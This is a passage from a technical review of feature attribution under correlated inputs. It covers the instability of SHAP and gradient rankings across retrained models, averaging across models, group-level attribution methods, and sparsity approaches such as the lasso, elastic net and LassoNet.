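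Caraker and colleagues show this pattern in a simulation. They varied how correlated two inputs were and how much their true effects differed, trained boosted trees, and measured how often two retrained models disagreed about which input was more important. Models that ranked the inputs at random would disagree half the time.

| Correlation | No difference in effect | Difference of 0.3 | Difference of 0.5 | Difference of 1.0 |
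|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 52% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.90 | 50% | 40% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 48% | 44% | 27% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 48% |

The exact thresholds are less certain than the pattern. At a correlation of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2, disagreement was 48% in this simulation but zero in another from the same paper.

Real datasets also show that strongly correlated inputs can keep a stable ranking when their importance differs enough. In records of breast tumours, two measures of size have a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and their order differed between retrained models 48% of the time. Another pair has a correlation of 0.82 but more distinct importance, and its order differed only 2% of the time. In a set of 32,581 loans, a borrower's age and length of credit history have a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times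 as important to the models, and the order never became unstable.

The paper's most precise results concern boosted trees, which XGBoost builds one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. Once a tree has used one of two correlated inputs, less of the signal remains for the other. With correlation ρ, the theory predicts that the input used first receives 1/(1 − ρ²) times the attribution of the second, which is 5.3 times at ρ = 0.9. In simulations, the trees used the first input only 1.3 to 2.5 times as often as the second, depending on the trees' depth. A corrected formula fits trees with a single split fairly well.

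The paper has no comparable formula for neural networks. It shows that the theorem applies if training makes one input dominant in each correlated group and any input in the group can become the dominant one. It does not prove that training meets these conditions.

### From 77 datasets to 500 inputs

To find out how common unstable rankings are, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets and ranked each model's inputs by average absolute SHAP value. They examined pairs of inputs with a correlation above 0.5 in absolute value, and counted a pair as unstable if more than 10% of the models ranked it in the less common order. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) had at least one unstable pair. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 inputs and 93% among those with 20 or more.

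We can infer little from the 68% figure about how much of a typical ranking would change, because a dataset counts if it has just one unstable pair. Datasets with more inputs have more pairs, and so more chances to count. Caraker and colleagues consider the figure a conservative lower bound because 20 models will often miss a pair that is only just unstable. But a pair whose true rate is below the threshold can also be counted as unstable. By their calculation, a pair with a true rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold. If a dataset had 30 independent pairs of this kind, the chance that at least one would cross it is 90%. The survey also left out weakly correlated pairs, so we can't tell from it how much correlation adds to the instability.

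The rankings of inputs in the breast tumour data were even less stable with neural networks. Across 20 networks, 87% of the pairs of inputs (380 of 435) were unstable, compared with 37% for XGBoost. The researchers used KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that relies on random sampling, so they checked how much of the instability came from the sampling by repeating the calculation 20 times on a single network. Only 11% of pairs were unstable in these repeats, so most of the instability came from differences between networks.

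Correlation cannot fully explain this instability either. In the paper's grouping, 69% of all pairs, or about 301, have both inputs in the same correlated group, so at least 79 of the 380 unstable pairs must combine inputs from different groups.

For XGBoost, part of the instability arose because each seed also changed the split of tumours into training and test sets. With the split fixed, the share of unstable pairs fell from 37% to 23%.

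A further experiment mainly checked whether a statistical test for unstable pairs still worked with up to 500 inputs, and it did. With 100 inputs, 305 of the 450 correlated pairs (68%) were unstable. With 500 inputs, 1,879 of 2,250 (84%) were. None of these experiments measured plain gradients, so the direct evidence on how retraining changes gradients comes from Woerl and colleagues.

### Averaging 25 or more models

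Since no complete ranking can match every model, Caraker and colleagues propose ranking inputs by their average importance across M retrained models:

φ̄ⱼ = (φⱼ(f₁) + … + φⱼ(f_M)) / M

They call this method DASH. Averaging leaves the mean difference between two inputs at Δ but reduces its standard deviation to σ/√M, so the probability of the wrong order falls to Φ(−Δ√M/σ). To bring it down to 5%, one needs

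M ≥ (1.645 σ/Δ)² ≈ 2.71 σ²/Δ²

The paper recommends averaging at least 25 models, which is enough when Δ is about a third of σ or more. In simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging 25 models reduced disagreement about inputs in the same group from 18.7% to 3.7%.

For the two size measures in the tumour data, Δ is only about 0.15σ, so the formula requires averaging about 120 models. With averages of 25, the order still changed 29.8% of the time. The paper reports no changes with averages of 50, but the researchers had trained only 50 models, and if every average used all of them, the order could not change. By the formula, an average of 50 would have the wrong order about 14% of the time.

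If two inputs are equally important, averaging over seeds shrinks the difference between their attributions but leaves its sign just as random, so the method also needs a rule for declaring ties. Caraker and colleagues treat two inputs as tied when their averages differ by less than 1.96 standard errors, so their ranking is no longer complete. Averaging over seeds on a single dataset can also produce a stable order for the wrong reason, because with enough seeds it will favour whichever input happened to be slightly more useful in that sample.

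Woerl and colleagues recommend averaging for image gradients too, over networks trained from different random starts. They calculate that the signal-to-noise ratio grows with the square root of the number of networks, so 30 networks would raise a ratio of 0.59 to about 3.2. They warn that this averaging removes only one arbitrary influence, and that the architecture and training settings still affect the result.

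In the earlier forecasting example, gradient descent and an adaptive optimizer started from the same weights but ended at different ones. Averaging more runs of each would make the two averages more precise but would not bring them closer together.

An average over models also doesn't explain the particular model in use. For example, a building's controller might use the model 20 − x₁. Averaging its gradient with the gradient of 20 − x₂ gives −½ for each thermometer, so an engineer who relied on the average would wrongly expect a fault in the right-hand thermometer, x₂, to affect the controller. Caraker and colleagues accept that the average describes what a type of model tends to learn. For debugging a particular model, they recommend reporting its own SHAP values with a warning about instability.

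The same conflict arises when a lender must explain a refusal. In a simulation with 25 models and five correlated measures of income, 43.2% of the 6,602 rejected applicants would have received a different main reason depending on which model the lender used. Averaging across the models gave every applicant a stable reason, but that reason reflects what the models had in common, which may not be what decided the application.

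One way to resolve the conflict is to average the models' predictions as well. Differentiation is linear, so the average of the models' gradients is the gradient of their average prediction. This does not hold for DASH, which averages absolute values. The model of 200 inputs has weights of 0.055 for one half and −0.045 for the other. If a second model has these weights swapped, the average prediction has a weight of 0.005 on every input, but the average absolute weight is 0.05, ten times as large.

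### Explanations as estimates

Averaging treats the attribution from one training run as a noisy measurement. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should treat all explanations of AI systems as statistical estimates and report their uncertainty. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it ran many tests without correcting for their number.

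The paper distinguishes estimation error, which includes variation between seeds and samples, from non-identifiability, in which several incompatible explanations fit equally well. Retraining can produce different attributions for either reason, so the disagreement alone doesn't show the cause. Repeating the study with more data helps to tell the two apart, because only estimation error should shrink as the sample grows.

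When an explanation is not identified, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the whole set of equally good explanations instead of just one. For linear models of the two thermometers, this set consists of all pairs of weights that add up to −1. Reporting only the average, (−½, −½), would hide the fact that the other pairs are equally good.

Retraining alone may not reveal the whole set. In the forecasting example, gradient descent that starts very close to zero always ends at nearly the same weights, although many others fit equally well. The spread would be narrow because the starting weights were small, but one might mistake this for precision. As the paper notes, better uncertainty estimates do not by themselves make an explanation identifiable.

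The paper also recommends checking whether a method finds equally convincing explanations in a network with random weights. If it does, the findings may depend little on what the trained network has learned.

### A cancer classifier with 60,660 inputs

In *Prediction-to-Pathway Tracing*, Grundy (2026) applied both checks, retraining and comparison with an untrained network, to a model with far more correlated inputs. The model identifies 33 tumour types from the activity of 60,660 genes, with 93.1% accuracy on test cases. Grundy ranked the genes using several attribution methods and tested whether the top genes were associated with known gene sets.

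Gradient times input gave 54 statistically significant associations, while the plain gradient gave none. Random sets of genes with similar activity levels gave 14.9 on average. Gradient times input also picked out well-known tissue markers. But rankings from untrained networks, and even rankings by average activity alone, also had significant associations that matched the tissue. A biologically plausible list of genes is therefore weak evidence that the attribution describes what the network learned.

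Grundy tested this more directly by replacing the values of the ten highest-ranked genes for each tumour type and measuring the drop in the classifier's margin, which is its lead for the correct type.

| Ranking of genes | Fall in the margin (logits) |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 29.3 |
| Gradient times input | 28.6 |
| Attributions from an untrained network | 19.9 |
| Average activity | 17.1 |
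| Plain gradient | less than 1 |
| Random genes with similar activity | less than 1 |

The trained network's attributions clearly did better than the controls, although ranking genes by average activity produced 60% of the fall that gradient times input did. The genes with the largest plain gradients had little effect on the classifications.

Differences in scale could also cause this failure of the plain gradient, even without correlation. Suppose one gene has a slope of 0.01 and its activity typically differs by 1,000 units between tumours, while another has a slope of 1 and differs by 0.1. Replacing the first gene's value changes the output by about 10 and replacing the second's by about 0.1, yet the plain gradient ranks the second gene far higher. Grundy does not separate the two causes. One could separate them by rescaling all genes to the same variance and then comparing genes that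 have close correlates with genes that do not.

Retraining also changed which genes came out as markers. Grundy measured the overlap between two sets of marker genes as the number of genes in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The average overlap was 0.23 between networks with different random starts and 0.20 between different configurations of the model. For two sets of equal size, an overlap of 0.23 means about 37% of the genes in each set are also in the other.

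Correlation between genes is a plausible cause of the differences in attributions between networks with different random starts. Many genes are active in the same tissue, so a network can recognise the tissue from any of several small groups of them. Differences in scale cannot by themselves explain the variation, because each gene has the same scale in every network. But Woerl and colleagues found that nonlinear training also makes attributions vary, and Grundy's comparison does not show how much of the variation comes from correlation and how much from training.

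## Attributing to groups of inputs

Retrained networks can rely on different members of the same correlated groups, as Grundy's cancer classifiers may have done. The contribution of a single gene can then differ between networks while the contribution of each group stays about the same. Scoring a whole group may therefore give a more stable explanation than scoring its members. How well this works depends on which inputs the group contains and whether the model uses what they share or the differences between them.

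### The precision of a group total

Least squares can estimate the total weight of a correlated group well even when it cannot estimate any single weight. For any combination of the estimated weights, a₁ŵ₁ + … + aₙŵₙ, the sampling variance is approximately

Var(aᵀŵ) = (σ²/N) · aᵀΣ⁻¹a

If a picks out one weight, the factor aᵀΣ⁻¹a is that input's VIF, which is 19.9 in the example of 200 equally correlated inputs. If a is a vector of ones, it gives the sum of all the weights. This vector is an eigenvector of Σ with eigenvalue 190.05, so the factor is 200/190.05, or about 1.05. With 8,000 cases and noise variance 1, the sum has a true value of 1 and a standard error of 0.011, whereas a single weight's standard error was ten times its true value.

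The sum is precise because the errors in the separate weights cancel. Any two of these errors have a correlation of about −0.005, because the fit compensates for one weight that is too high by lowering the others. Independent errors would give the sum a factor of 200 × 19.9 = 3,980, but with 200 weights these small correlations remove almost all of that variance. Uncorrelated inputs would give a factor of 200, so correlation between the inputs makes this sum easier to estimate.

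In *Average group effect of strongly correlated predictor variables is estimable*, Tsao (2018) proves a similar result without assuming equal correlations. As the correlations within a group of q inputs approach 1, the variance of the estimated average weight falls towards 1/q of what it would be for uncorrelated inputs. The result requires the group to be at most weakly correlated with the other inputs.

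Tsao's example is a classic dataset that relates the heat given off by 13 cement samples to four ingredients. The ingredients form two pairs, with correlations of −0.82 and −0.97. The four separate weights have standard errors between 14 and 39, and three of the estimates are smaller than their standard errors. The average weights of the two pairs are 14.7 and 17.9, with standard errors of about 1.5.

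Because the correlations are negative, Tsao reverses the sign of one ingredient in each pair before averaging, so the first average describes what happens when one ingredient increases and the other decreases. *Group least squares regression for linear models with strongly correlated predictor variables* (2018) interprets such combinations as the expected change in the target when the inputs change together.

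### Shifting a group in a nonlinear model

In a nonlinear model, the matching quantity is the sum of the group's partial derivatives. If every input in a group G rises by t and the other inputs stay fixed, the chain rule gives, at t = 0,

d/dt f(x + t·1_G) = Σ_{j∈G} ∂f/∂xⱼ

where 1_G is a list with 1 for each member of the group and 0 for every other input. For the two thermometers, the sum is −1 whether the model is 20 − x₁, 20 − x₂ or any linear mixture that fits the data. Group sums can also be accurate early in training. After ten steps of gradient descent in the 200-input example, about 47% of the weights had the wrong sign, but their sum was already almost exactly 1.

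An unweighted sum of the partial derivatives is appropriate only if the inputs rise together by equal amounts. On the line 2x + y = 7, y falls by 2 when x rises by 1, so the data determine only the weighted sum ∂f/∂x − 2∂f/∂y, and the unweighted sum depends on the arbitrary number c. For a group of strongly correlated inputs, rescaling them to variance 1 and reversing signs where necessary makes equal shifts realistic.

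The derivatives must also keep their signs until they are added. Rankings often use absolute or root-mean-square derivatives, which can't cancel when added, and that cancellation is what makes the total stable. In both models of 200 inputs the weights sum to 1, but their absolute values sum to 1 in the first and 10 in the second.

### Three ways to score a group

An analyst can add up the attributions of a group's members, perturb or remove the whole group at once, or calculate Shapley values for groups instead of single inputs. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) propose the third option in *groupShapley*, which applies the SHAP formula to groups and reveals all of a group's inputs at once. The computation needed for exact Shapley values doubles with each additional input or group, so replacing 50 inputs with 5 groups reduces it by a factor of more than 10¹³.

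Owen values are a related method that also divides each group's score among its members. Each input's score is the average change in the model's output when that input is revealed, taken over all orders that keep the members of each group together. The members' scores add up to the score the group would receive if it were treated as a single input.

These methods can give different results for a simple product. Let f = x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1), with x₁ and x₂ as a group, x₃ on its own, and missing inputs set to 0.

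| Method | Score for the group of x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|
| Sum of gradient times input | 2 |
| Fall in output when both are set to 0 | 1 |
| Sum of integrated gradients or of SHAP values | 2/3 |
| Groups as players, or sum of Owen values | 1/2 |

The output is only 1, so gradient times input counts the product more than once. Setting the group to 0 removes the whole output, and so does setting x₃ to 0, so those two scores would also add up to 2. The last two rows divide the output without double counting. Ordinary SHAP splits the three-way interaction equally among three inputs, while the group version splits it equally between two groups.

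When an interaction involves just two inputs, each in a different group, dividing it among inputs gives the same result as dividing it among groups, because each input receives half and so does each group. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) shows that, for Shapley importance in general, two-way interactions between groups cancel out when the sum of the members' scores is subtracted from the group's score, but higher-order interactions usually leave a remainder.

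Jullum and colleagues prove that the SHAP values of a group's members sum to the group's own SHAP value if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group, and the groups are statistically independent. Under these conditions, what a group adds to the expected output doesn't depend on which other groups are already known. Summing the members' values and computing the group's value directly both give f_G(x) − E[f_G], where f_G is the group's own function.

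When inputs are dependent, conditional SHAP can give a group a different score depending on whether we add its members' scores or treat the group as a single player, even for a linear model. Suppose three thermometers always agree, and the prediction is 6 units above average. Each thermometer receives 2, so a group of two receives 4 and the remaining thermometer receives 2. If the groups are the players, each receives 3, because either one reveals the temperature. Adding members' scores gives a group a higher score for containing more copies of the same information.

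Jullum and colleagues measured such differences in simulations with ten normally distributed inputs, divided into three or five groups. In linear models, the gap between the two methods grew as correlation increased, and adding products of inputs from different groups had no visible effect. In a model with curved interactions between pairs of inputs from different groups, the gap was large even when all inputs were independent. Exact values should agree when only pairs interact, so this gap may be due to approximation error, as each expected output was an average over 1,000 random samples.

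### Blocks of ocean cells

Krell and colleagues tested grouping on their artificial sea-surface temperature maps, where the correct score for a block is the sum of its cells' true contributions. They scored square blocks from 1×1 to 8×8 cells in two ways, by running SHAP with each block as a single input and by running it on single cells and adding up the results. SHAP needed 10,000 model evaluations per map before its cell scores became stable, so they limited the test to four of the ten networks in each setting.

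The match with the truth improved most between 1×1 and 2×2 blocks, and agreement between networks improved in a very similar way. The gain tended to be larger where correlations were stronger. Krell and colleagues therefore attribute most of the disagreement to neighbouring cells.

Summing scores over blocks would not improve the match to the truth if the true contributions and the errors both varied independently from cell to cell. The improvement suggests that neighbouring errors tended to cancel, although it could also arise if neighbouring true contributions tended to have the same sign. Results for the largest blocks are based on few values, because an 18 × 32 grid holds at most about a dozen 8 × 8 blocks.

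Adding up cell scores worked as well as running SHAP on whole blocks. Krell and colleagues take this as evidence that correlation had not made SHAP inaccurate, since they would otherwise expect the two methods to differ. But the benchmark's target is additive and they use interventional SHAP, so for a network that has learned the target, the two methods must give the same block scores however strong the correlations are. Their agreement here therefore gives little reason to expect them to agree in models with interactions.

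### Block scores based on co-movement

Another approach scores inputs by how they vary with the model's output in the data, without computing gradients or altering any inputs. Sengupta, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI*, subtract a central value from each input and from the output, then multiply the two for every case. If Nⱼ is the sum of these products for input j and Dⱼ the sum of their absolute values, the score is

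CIRⱼ = ½ (1 + Nⱼ/Dⱼ)

A score of 1 means the input and the output are always on the same side of their central values, 0 means they are always on opposite sides, and ½ is neutral. BlockCIR, a version for groups, sums the members' N's and sums their D's before dividing.

Two models with the same outputs on the data always receive the same scores, so these scores aren't arbitrary in the way gradients are. For the same reason, they cannot show which of two identical thermometers a model uses. A block's score is a weighted average of its members' scores, so adding duplicates doesn't inflate it. However, it can never exceed the highest member's score, even if the inputs are informative only in combination.

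Sengupta and colleagues used 29 datasets, including one with artificial blocks of correlated genes. They report that the highest-ranked genes in that dataset changed little when they scored groups instead of single genes. The ranking itself may still be wrong. In a test of single inputs with a known answer, their ranking had a rank correlation (Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders) of only 0.29 with the true ranking, compared with 0.82 with SHAP's. Across the classification datasets, their eight highest-ranked inputs gave an average accuracy of 0.62, compared with 0.77 for the eight chosen by permutation importance.

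They also report a score of 0.0046 for an input with a sinusoidal effect, as an example of a nonlinear relationship that the method misses. The formula above should give a score of about ½ for an input with no overall tendency to rise or fall with the output, so this score may come from a different formula.

A follow-up by Sengupta, Khadka and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability of Complex AI Models with Correlation Impact Ratio*, changes the definition of BlockCIR. It first combines the block's inputs, using non-negative weights that maximise the correlation with the output, and then scores the combination. But the printed formula for the score simplifies to

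CIR = δ² / (δ² + 2 Var(x) + 2 Var(y))

where δ is the difference between the mean of the input x and the mean of the output y. The covariance of x and y does not appear, so shuffling the input among the cases would leave the score unchanged. This formula cannot measure association, although the paper describes the score as an increasing function of the squared correlation.

The experiments compared block scores with SHAP, LIME and other methods, using 100 random resamples to estimate uncertainty. One dataset contained 6,000 simulated records from 20 vehicle sensors with built-in correlations. In their summary of the results, Sengupta and colleagues rate the method's handling of groups slightly below most of its other aspects.

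In *MCIR*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the earlier scores do not directly measure what an input adds beyond its correlated neighbours. Their new score divides that additional information by the information that the input and its neighbours carry together. It showed its clearest advantage when they deliberately added near-duplicates, but comparisons on real data were mixed. Exact duplicates score zero, so the two thermometers' scores would add up to zero even though the pair completely determines the prediction.

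### When the signal is a contrast

A group of inputs can matter even when shifting all its inputs equally has no effect. Take f = x₁ − x₂, where both inputs have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.99. The two inputs determine the output completely, but their partial derivatives, 1 and −1, sum to zero because raising both inputs equally leaves the output unchanged.

Other group scores do detect the pair. With a baseline of zero, the pair's integrated gradients add up to x₁ − x₂, the whole output. At (1.1, 0.9), for example, they are 1.1 and −0.9, which add up to 0.2. Shuffling the pair as a unit across cases raises the mean squared error by 0.04, twice the output's variance. Shuffling either input alone raises the error by 2, so the two separate scores add up to 4. This is 100 times the pair's score because separate shuffling creates differences between x₁ and x₂ far larger than any in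 the data.

The first version of BlockCIR gives this pair the neutral score of ½, because the two N's cancel. The second version allows only non-negative weights, so it cannot form a difference. Its best result comes from using x₁ alone, which has a correlation of only 0.07 with the output. A variant in the same paper allows negative weights and would find the difference, which has a correlation of 1 with the output.

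The difference between the two weights is much harder to estimate than their sum, with a variance factor of 200 compared with 1.005 for the sum. But the data may still be sufficient to estimate it. If the target is x₁ − x₂ plus noise of the same variance, the true difference is 2, and 100 cases estimate it with a standard error of 0.2. Reporting only the group total would then discard a clearly detectable difference.

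For a pair, an analyst can report both parts by treating the mean and the difference of x₁ and x₂ as the inputs. The derivative with respect to the mean is the sum of the two partial derivatives, and the derivative with respect to the difference is half of ∂f/∂x₁ − ∂f/∂x₂. Here these derivatives are 0 and 1. A group of 200 inputs has 199 independent contrasts, so the analyst needs some idea of which contrasts matter.

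### Opposite accounts of a fog forecast

In *Aggregation strategies to improve XAI for geoscience models*, Krell, Kamangir and colleagues (2023) found a likely case of such a contrast in FogNet, a neural network that forecasts fog 24 hours ahead at an airport on the Texas coast. Its input is 384 maps, each 32 × 32 cells, of quantities such as wind, humidity and temperature at different altitudes and times. The maps fall into five groups of physically related variables. The researchers shuffled small patches of single maps, then whole maps, then whole groups, and measured how much worse the forecasts became.

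The group that includes surface moisture and vertical air movement ranked first of the five in importance when the scores of its patches or maps were added up, but last when each group was shuffled as a whole. The group with temperature and relative humidity at different altitudes had almost no importance in small patches but considerable importance as a whole.

Krell and colleagues explain the second result by noting that coastal fog often forms when temperature rises with altitude, so the temperature difference between altitudes is much more informative than the temperature at any one altitude. The first result may have the same cause as the score of 4 for x₁ − x₂. Shuffling one map at a time creates unrealistic combinations with the unshuffled maps, and adding up the resulting losses can exaggerate the group's importance.

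Retraining the network without each group in turn gave more even scores, which suggests that the remaining inputs could partly replace the missing group. This test is practical only for large groups, because training takes more than two hours and retraining without each of the 393,216 input values would take about 90 years.

The methods for scoring whole groups also ranked the five groups differently, and there is no known correct ranking to check them against. Krell and colleagues recommend comparing several groupings and treating each result as the answer to a different question. A low score for a patch means the network hardly depends on that patch alone, but the patch may still be part of a larger pattern the network uses.

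### Choosing the groups

Jullum and colleagues suggest forming groups by meaning or by statistical dependence. In a model of car insurance claims, they grouped 23 inputs by meaning into personal information, driving record and details of the car. For a driver with a revoked licence and ten penalty points, the driving record greatly raised the predicted probability of a claim. Such groups are easy to explain to a customer, but they need not be independent. For example, a driver's income and the car's value are in different groups but may well be correlated.

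Clustering inputs by correlation avoids some of these overlaps but requires a cut-off. Krell and colleagues object that a cut-off treats each pair of inputs as either correlated or not, and that the results depend on where the analyst sets it. Dividing a map into square blocks also misses correlations between distant regions, which are common in climate data. Group lasso, a training penalty that keeps or drops whole groups of inputs, also requires choosing the groups.

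Group totals can be imprecise if the groups are poorly chosen. Suppose an analyst splits the 200 equally correlated inputs into two groups of 100. The variance factor for each group's total is then about 1,000, compared with 1.05 for the total of all 200. With 8,000 cases, each group's total has a standard error of 0.35, while its true value is 0.5 if every weight is 0.005. The model with weights of 0.055 and −0.045 makes almost the same predictions as the model with equal weights, but its group totals would be 5.5 and −4.5 if the split separated the positive weights from the negative ones.

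## Requiring the model or the explanation to be sparse

An analyst who has no good way to group the inputs can instead require the attributions to be sparse, meaning that only a few are nonzero. The analyst can keep a trained model's largest attributions and set the rest to zero, or can change the model itself, either by penalizing its gradients during training or by training a model that reads only a few of the inputs.

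An explanation that omits some of a model's inputs can be badly misleading when inputs are correlated. *MoreauGrad* (2023) calculates sparse maps for image classifiers by adding penalties to the explanation, but the classifier still depends on the pixels that the map leaves out. In the model of 200 inputs with weights of 0.055 and −0.045, the 100 largest weights are all positive. Using only those weights, we would predict that raising every input by 1 raises the output by 5.5, but the output rises by 1. The 100 retained terms have a combined variance of 28.8, compared with 0.975 for the whole output, because the omitted terms cancel most of their variation.

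### How the lasso chooses

The lasso is the standard way to make a linear model sparse. It minimises

½E[(y − wᵀx)²] + α(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)

For a single input with variance 1 and a positive covariance c with the target, the solution is w = c − α if c is larger than α, and zero otherwise. Ridge regression would shrink the weight, but never to zero.

With several inputs, the same rule applies to the residual, the part of the target that the model has not yet explained. An input keeps a weight of zero while its covariance with the residual is at most α in absolute value. When α is very large, all weights are zero. As α is gradually lowered, the input with the largest covariance enters first. As its weight grows, it explains part of the target, and the covariance of its near-duplicates with the residual shrinks.

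In the earlier example, two inputs have a correlation of 0.99 with each other, and their correlations with the target are 0.50 and 0.48. At α = 0.1, the first has a weight of 0.4. The covariance of the second with the residual is then 0.48 − 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.084, which is below 0.1, so its weight is zero. The second input gets a nonzero weight only when α falls below about 0.008, and that weight is negative.

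Chance can easily reverse the two correlations in another sample, and the second input would then receive the whole 0.4 and the first would receive nothing. At α = 0.1, a gap of 0.004 between the correlations is enough to exclude the weaker input, while the correlations of two equally useful inputs typically differ by about 0.014 in a sample of 100 cases. The penalty also doesn't determine how to divide weight between identical inputs. If the weights of two such inputs must add up to 1, the pairs (1, 0) and (½, ½) both have a penalty of α.

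*Cluster Stability Selection* (Faletto and Bien, 2022) proves a precise version of this. The target depends on a hidden variable Z and, slightly less strongly, on an observed input x₃. The analyst sees two equally good proxies for Z, each equal to Z plus a little noise. As the sample grows and the proxies become more alike, the lasso selects one of the proxies first, each with a probability approaching ½, and x₃ second. The proxies must become more alike because, at a fixed correlation of 0.99, the typical chance gap shrinks to 0.0014 with 10,000 cases, and the lasso would usually keep both proxies.

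### The irrepresentable condition

Suppose only some inputs have nonzero true weights. Whether the lasso can find exactly those inputs depends on how well they predict the irrelevant ones. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, proved that, apart from a technicality, it can do so reliably in large samples if and only if an "irrepresentable condition" holds. In the notation of *Constraints and Conditions* (2016), the basic form requires every entry of

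Σ₂₁ Σ₁₁⁻¹ sign(β)

to be smaller than 1 in absolute value. Here Σ₁₁ contains the covariances among the true inputs, Σ₂₁ those between irrelevant and true inputs, and sign(β) the signs of the true weights. To check one irrelevant input, regress it on the true inputs and add up the resulting weights, reversing the sign for any true input with a negative effect.

The condition can fail even when no inputs are near-duplicates. Let y = x₁ + x₂, where the two inputs are independent, and let an irrelevant input x₃ have a correlation of 0.6 with each. The sum is then 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. The covariance of x₃ with y is also 1.2, while that of each true input is 1, so x₃ enters the model first as α decreases. It stays in at every smaller positive α, no matter how many cases are collected.

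Now take ten true inputs with equal positive weights and let all correlations be 0.95. Regressing an irrelevant input on the true ones gives each a weight of 0.95/(1 + 9 × 0.95), so the sum is

(10 × 0.95)/(1 + 9 × 0.95) = 9.5/9.55 = 0.995

This is only just below the limit of 1, so the condition holds with almost no margin. *Factor-Adjusted Regularized Model Selection* (2016) warns that a margin near zero makes it hard to both select the right model and estimate its weights accurately.

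In an example with 8,000 cases and noise of variance 1, the penalty lowers the estimated weight of each relevant input by α/9.55, which leaves a residual whose covariance with every irrelevant input is 0.995α. At α = 0.5, the weights fall by about 0.05, and each irrelevant input's covariance with the residual is only 0.0026 below α, the limit for entry. The chance covariance between an irrelevant input and the noise has a standard error of the same size, so the input crosses the limit about one time in six. With 190 irrelevant inputs, the lasso is almost certain to admit some. If the inputs were uncorrelated, α = 0.05 would lower the weights by the same amount and leave a margin of more than four standard errors.

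If five of the ten true weights were positive and five negative, their signs would sum to zero, well within the limit. But the penalty would then shrink each true weight by 20α, because differences between the inputs hardly vary. Even α = 0.05 would eliminate true weights of size 1. *Constraints and Conditions* notes that the irrepresentable condition only keeps false inputs out, and that finding the true ones also requires their weights to be large enough.

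Analysts usually choose α for predictive accuracy, which requires a smaller penalty than selecting the correct inputs does. According to *Least angle and ℓ1 penalized regression* (2008), the resulting models are likely to contain the true inputs along with some irrelevant ones, so the lasso is better at shortlisting inputs than at making the final selection. *Quasi-Likelihood and/or Robust Estimation in High Dimensions* (2012) adds that discarding small weights and refitting can often improve the selection under much weaker conditions.

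### Elastic net, group lasso and stability selection

Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, add a ridge penalty to the lasso, so that strongly correlated inputs tend to enter or leave together. The elastic net's penalty is

α(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) + (γ/2)(w₁² + … + wₙ²)

In the example with correlations of 0.50 and 0.48, the elastic net with α = 0.1 and γ = 1 gives weights of 0.14 and 0.12. Reversing the correlations now only swaps these similar weights. *CCMP* (2025) says the elastic net makes sparsity independent of an arbitrary choice. However, sharing weight between near-duplicates is also a choice, which makes the model less sparse and gives them similar weights even if only one has a true effect.

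The group lasso penalizes the length of each group's list of weights:

α Σ_g √n_g · ‖w_g‖

where n_g is the number of inputs in group g. This penalty has a kink only where all of a group's weights are zero, so whole groups enter or leave the model. It removes the competition between near-duplicates in the same group, but a single useful member can bring in all the others, and the analyst has to choose the groups beforehand.

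Stability selection is meant to reduce the role of chance by running the lasso on many random halves of the data and keeping the inputs it selects in more than, say, 60% of runs. When inputs are near-duplicates, this method can rank them below a weaker input. In Faletto and Bien's theorem, the lasso selects each proxy in about half of the runs and the weaker x₃ in nearly all of them, so a 60% threshold discards both proxies.

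Faletto and Bien also simulated 200 cases with ten proxies for Z, ten weaker true inputs and 80 irrelevant ones. Any single proxy would have predicted the target better than any of the other 90 inputs, yet the proxies entered the model less often than many of the weaker inputs. Lowering the threshold is a poor solution because, as *Accept-Reject Lasso* (2025) points out, keeping inputs that enter in only a few runs lets in redundant ones. Faletto and Bien instead count the runs in which at least one member of a cluster enters. They prove that, in the setting of their theorem, this ranks the pair of proxies at least as high as x₃ in large samples. The analyst then learns that the cluster matters, but not which proxy in it does.

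### Neural networks that read few inputs

An input cannot affect a neural network if all its weights in the first layer are zero. Its partial derivative is then zero everywhere, both on and off the data manifold. Lemhadri, Ruan and colleagues (2019), in *LassoNet*, achieve this by adding a linear model to an ordinary network g:

f(x) = θᵀx + g(x)

LassoNet minimises the prediction error plus α(|θ₁| + … + |θₙ|), where θⱼ is the weight on a direct linear connection from input j to the output. It also requires that no first-layer weight of input j exceed M|θⱼ| in size, so input j drops out of the whole network when the penalty reduces θⱼ to zero. Setting M = 0 leaves only the lasso, and a very large M gives an ordinary network. Training starts with all inputs and removes more of them as α gradually increases.

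This method has the same problem with duplicates as the lasso. If two inputs are identical, one can move half of the first input's weights to the second, in both the linear part and the first layer. This does not change the predictions, the penalty or the constraints, so the objective does not determine whether the network uses one input or both.

In *Adversarial LassoNet*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the selected inputs vary between runs, using the same measure of overlap that Grundy used for marker genes. For LassoNet, the overlap was 0.456 on images of digits whose colour was misleadingly correlated with the class, and 0.66 on protein measurements from mice. If the sets are equal in size, about 63% and 80% of the inputs selected in one run are selected again in another. When they also trained the network on inputs shifted slightly in the direction that most increases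 the error, the overlap rose to 0.519 and 0.71. Replacing these shifts with a penalty on the size of the gradient gave an overlap of 0.65 on the mouse data, no better than plain LassoNet. The study did not vary the correlations between inputs, so it does not show how much of the disagreement between runs those correlations cause.

Even the number of selected inputs can vary widely. In the same study, LassoNet kept 119 of the 1,264 variables in a set of spectra for lung cancer screening, while the modified version kept 256. Their test accuracies were 72.1% and 76.4%, but the dataset had only 87 samples, about 17 of which were used for testing.

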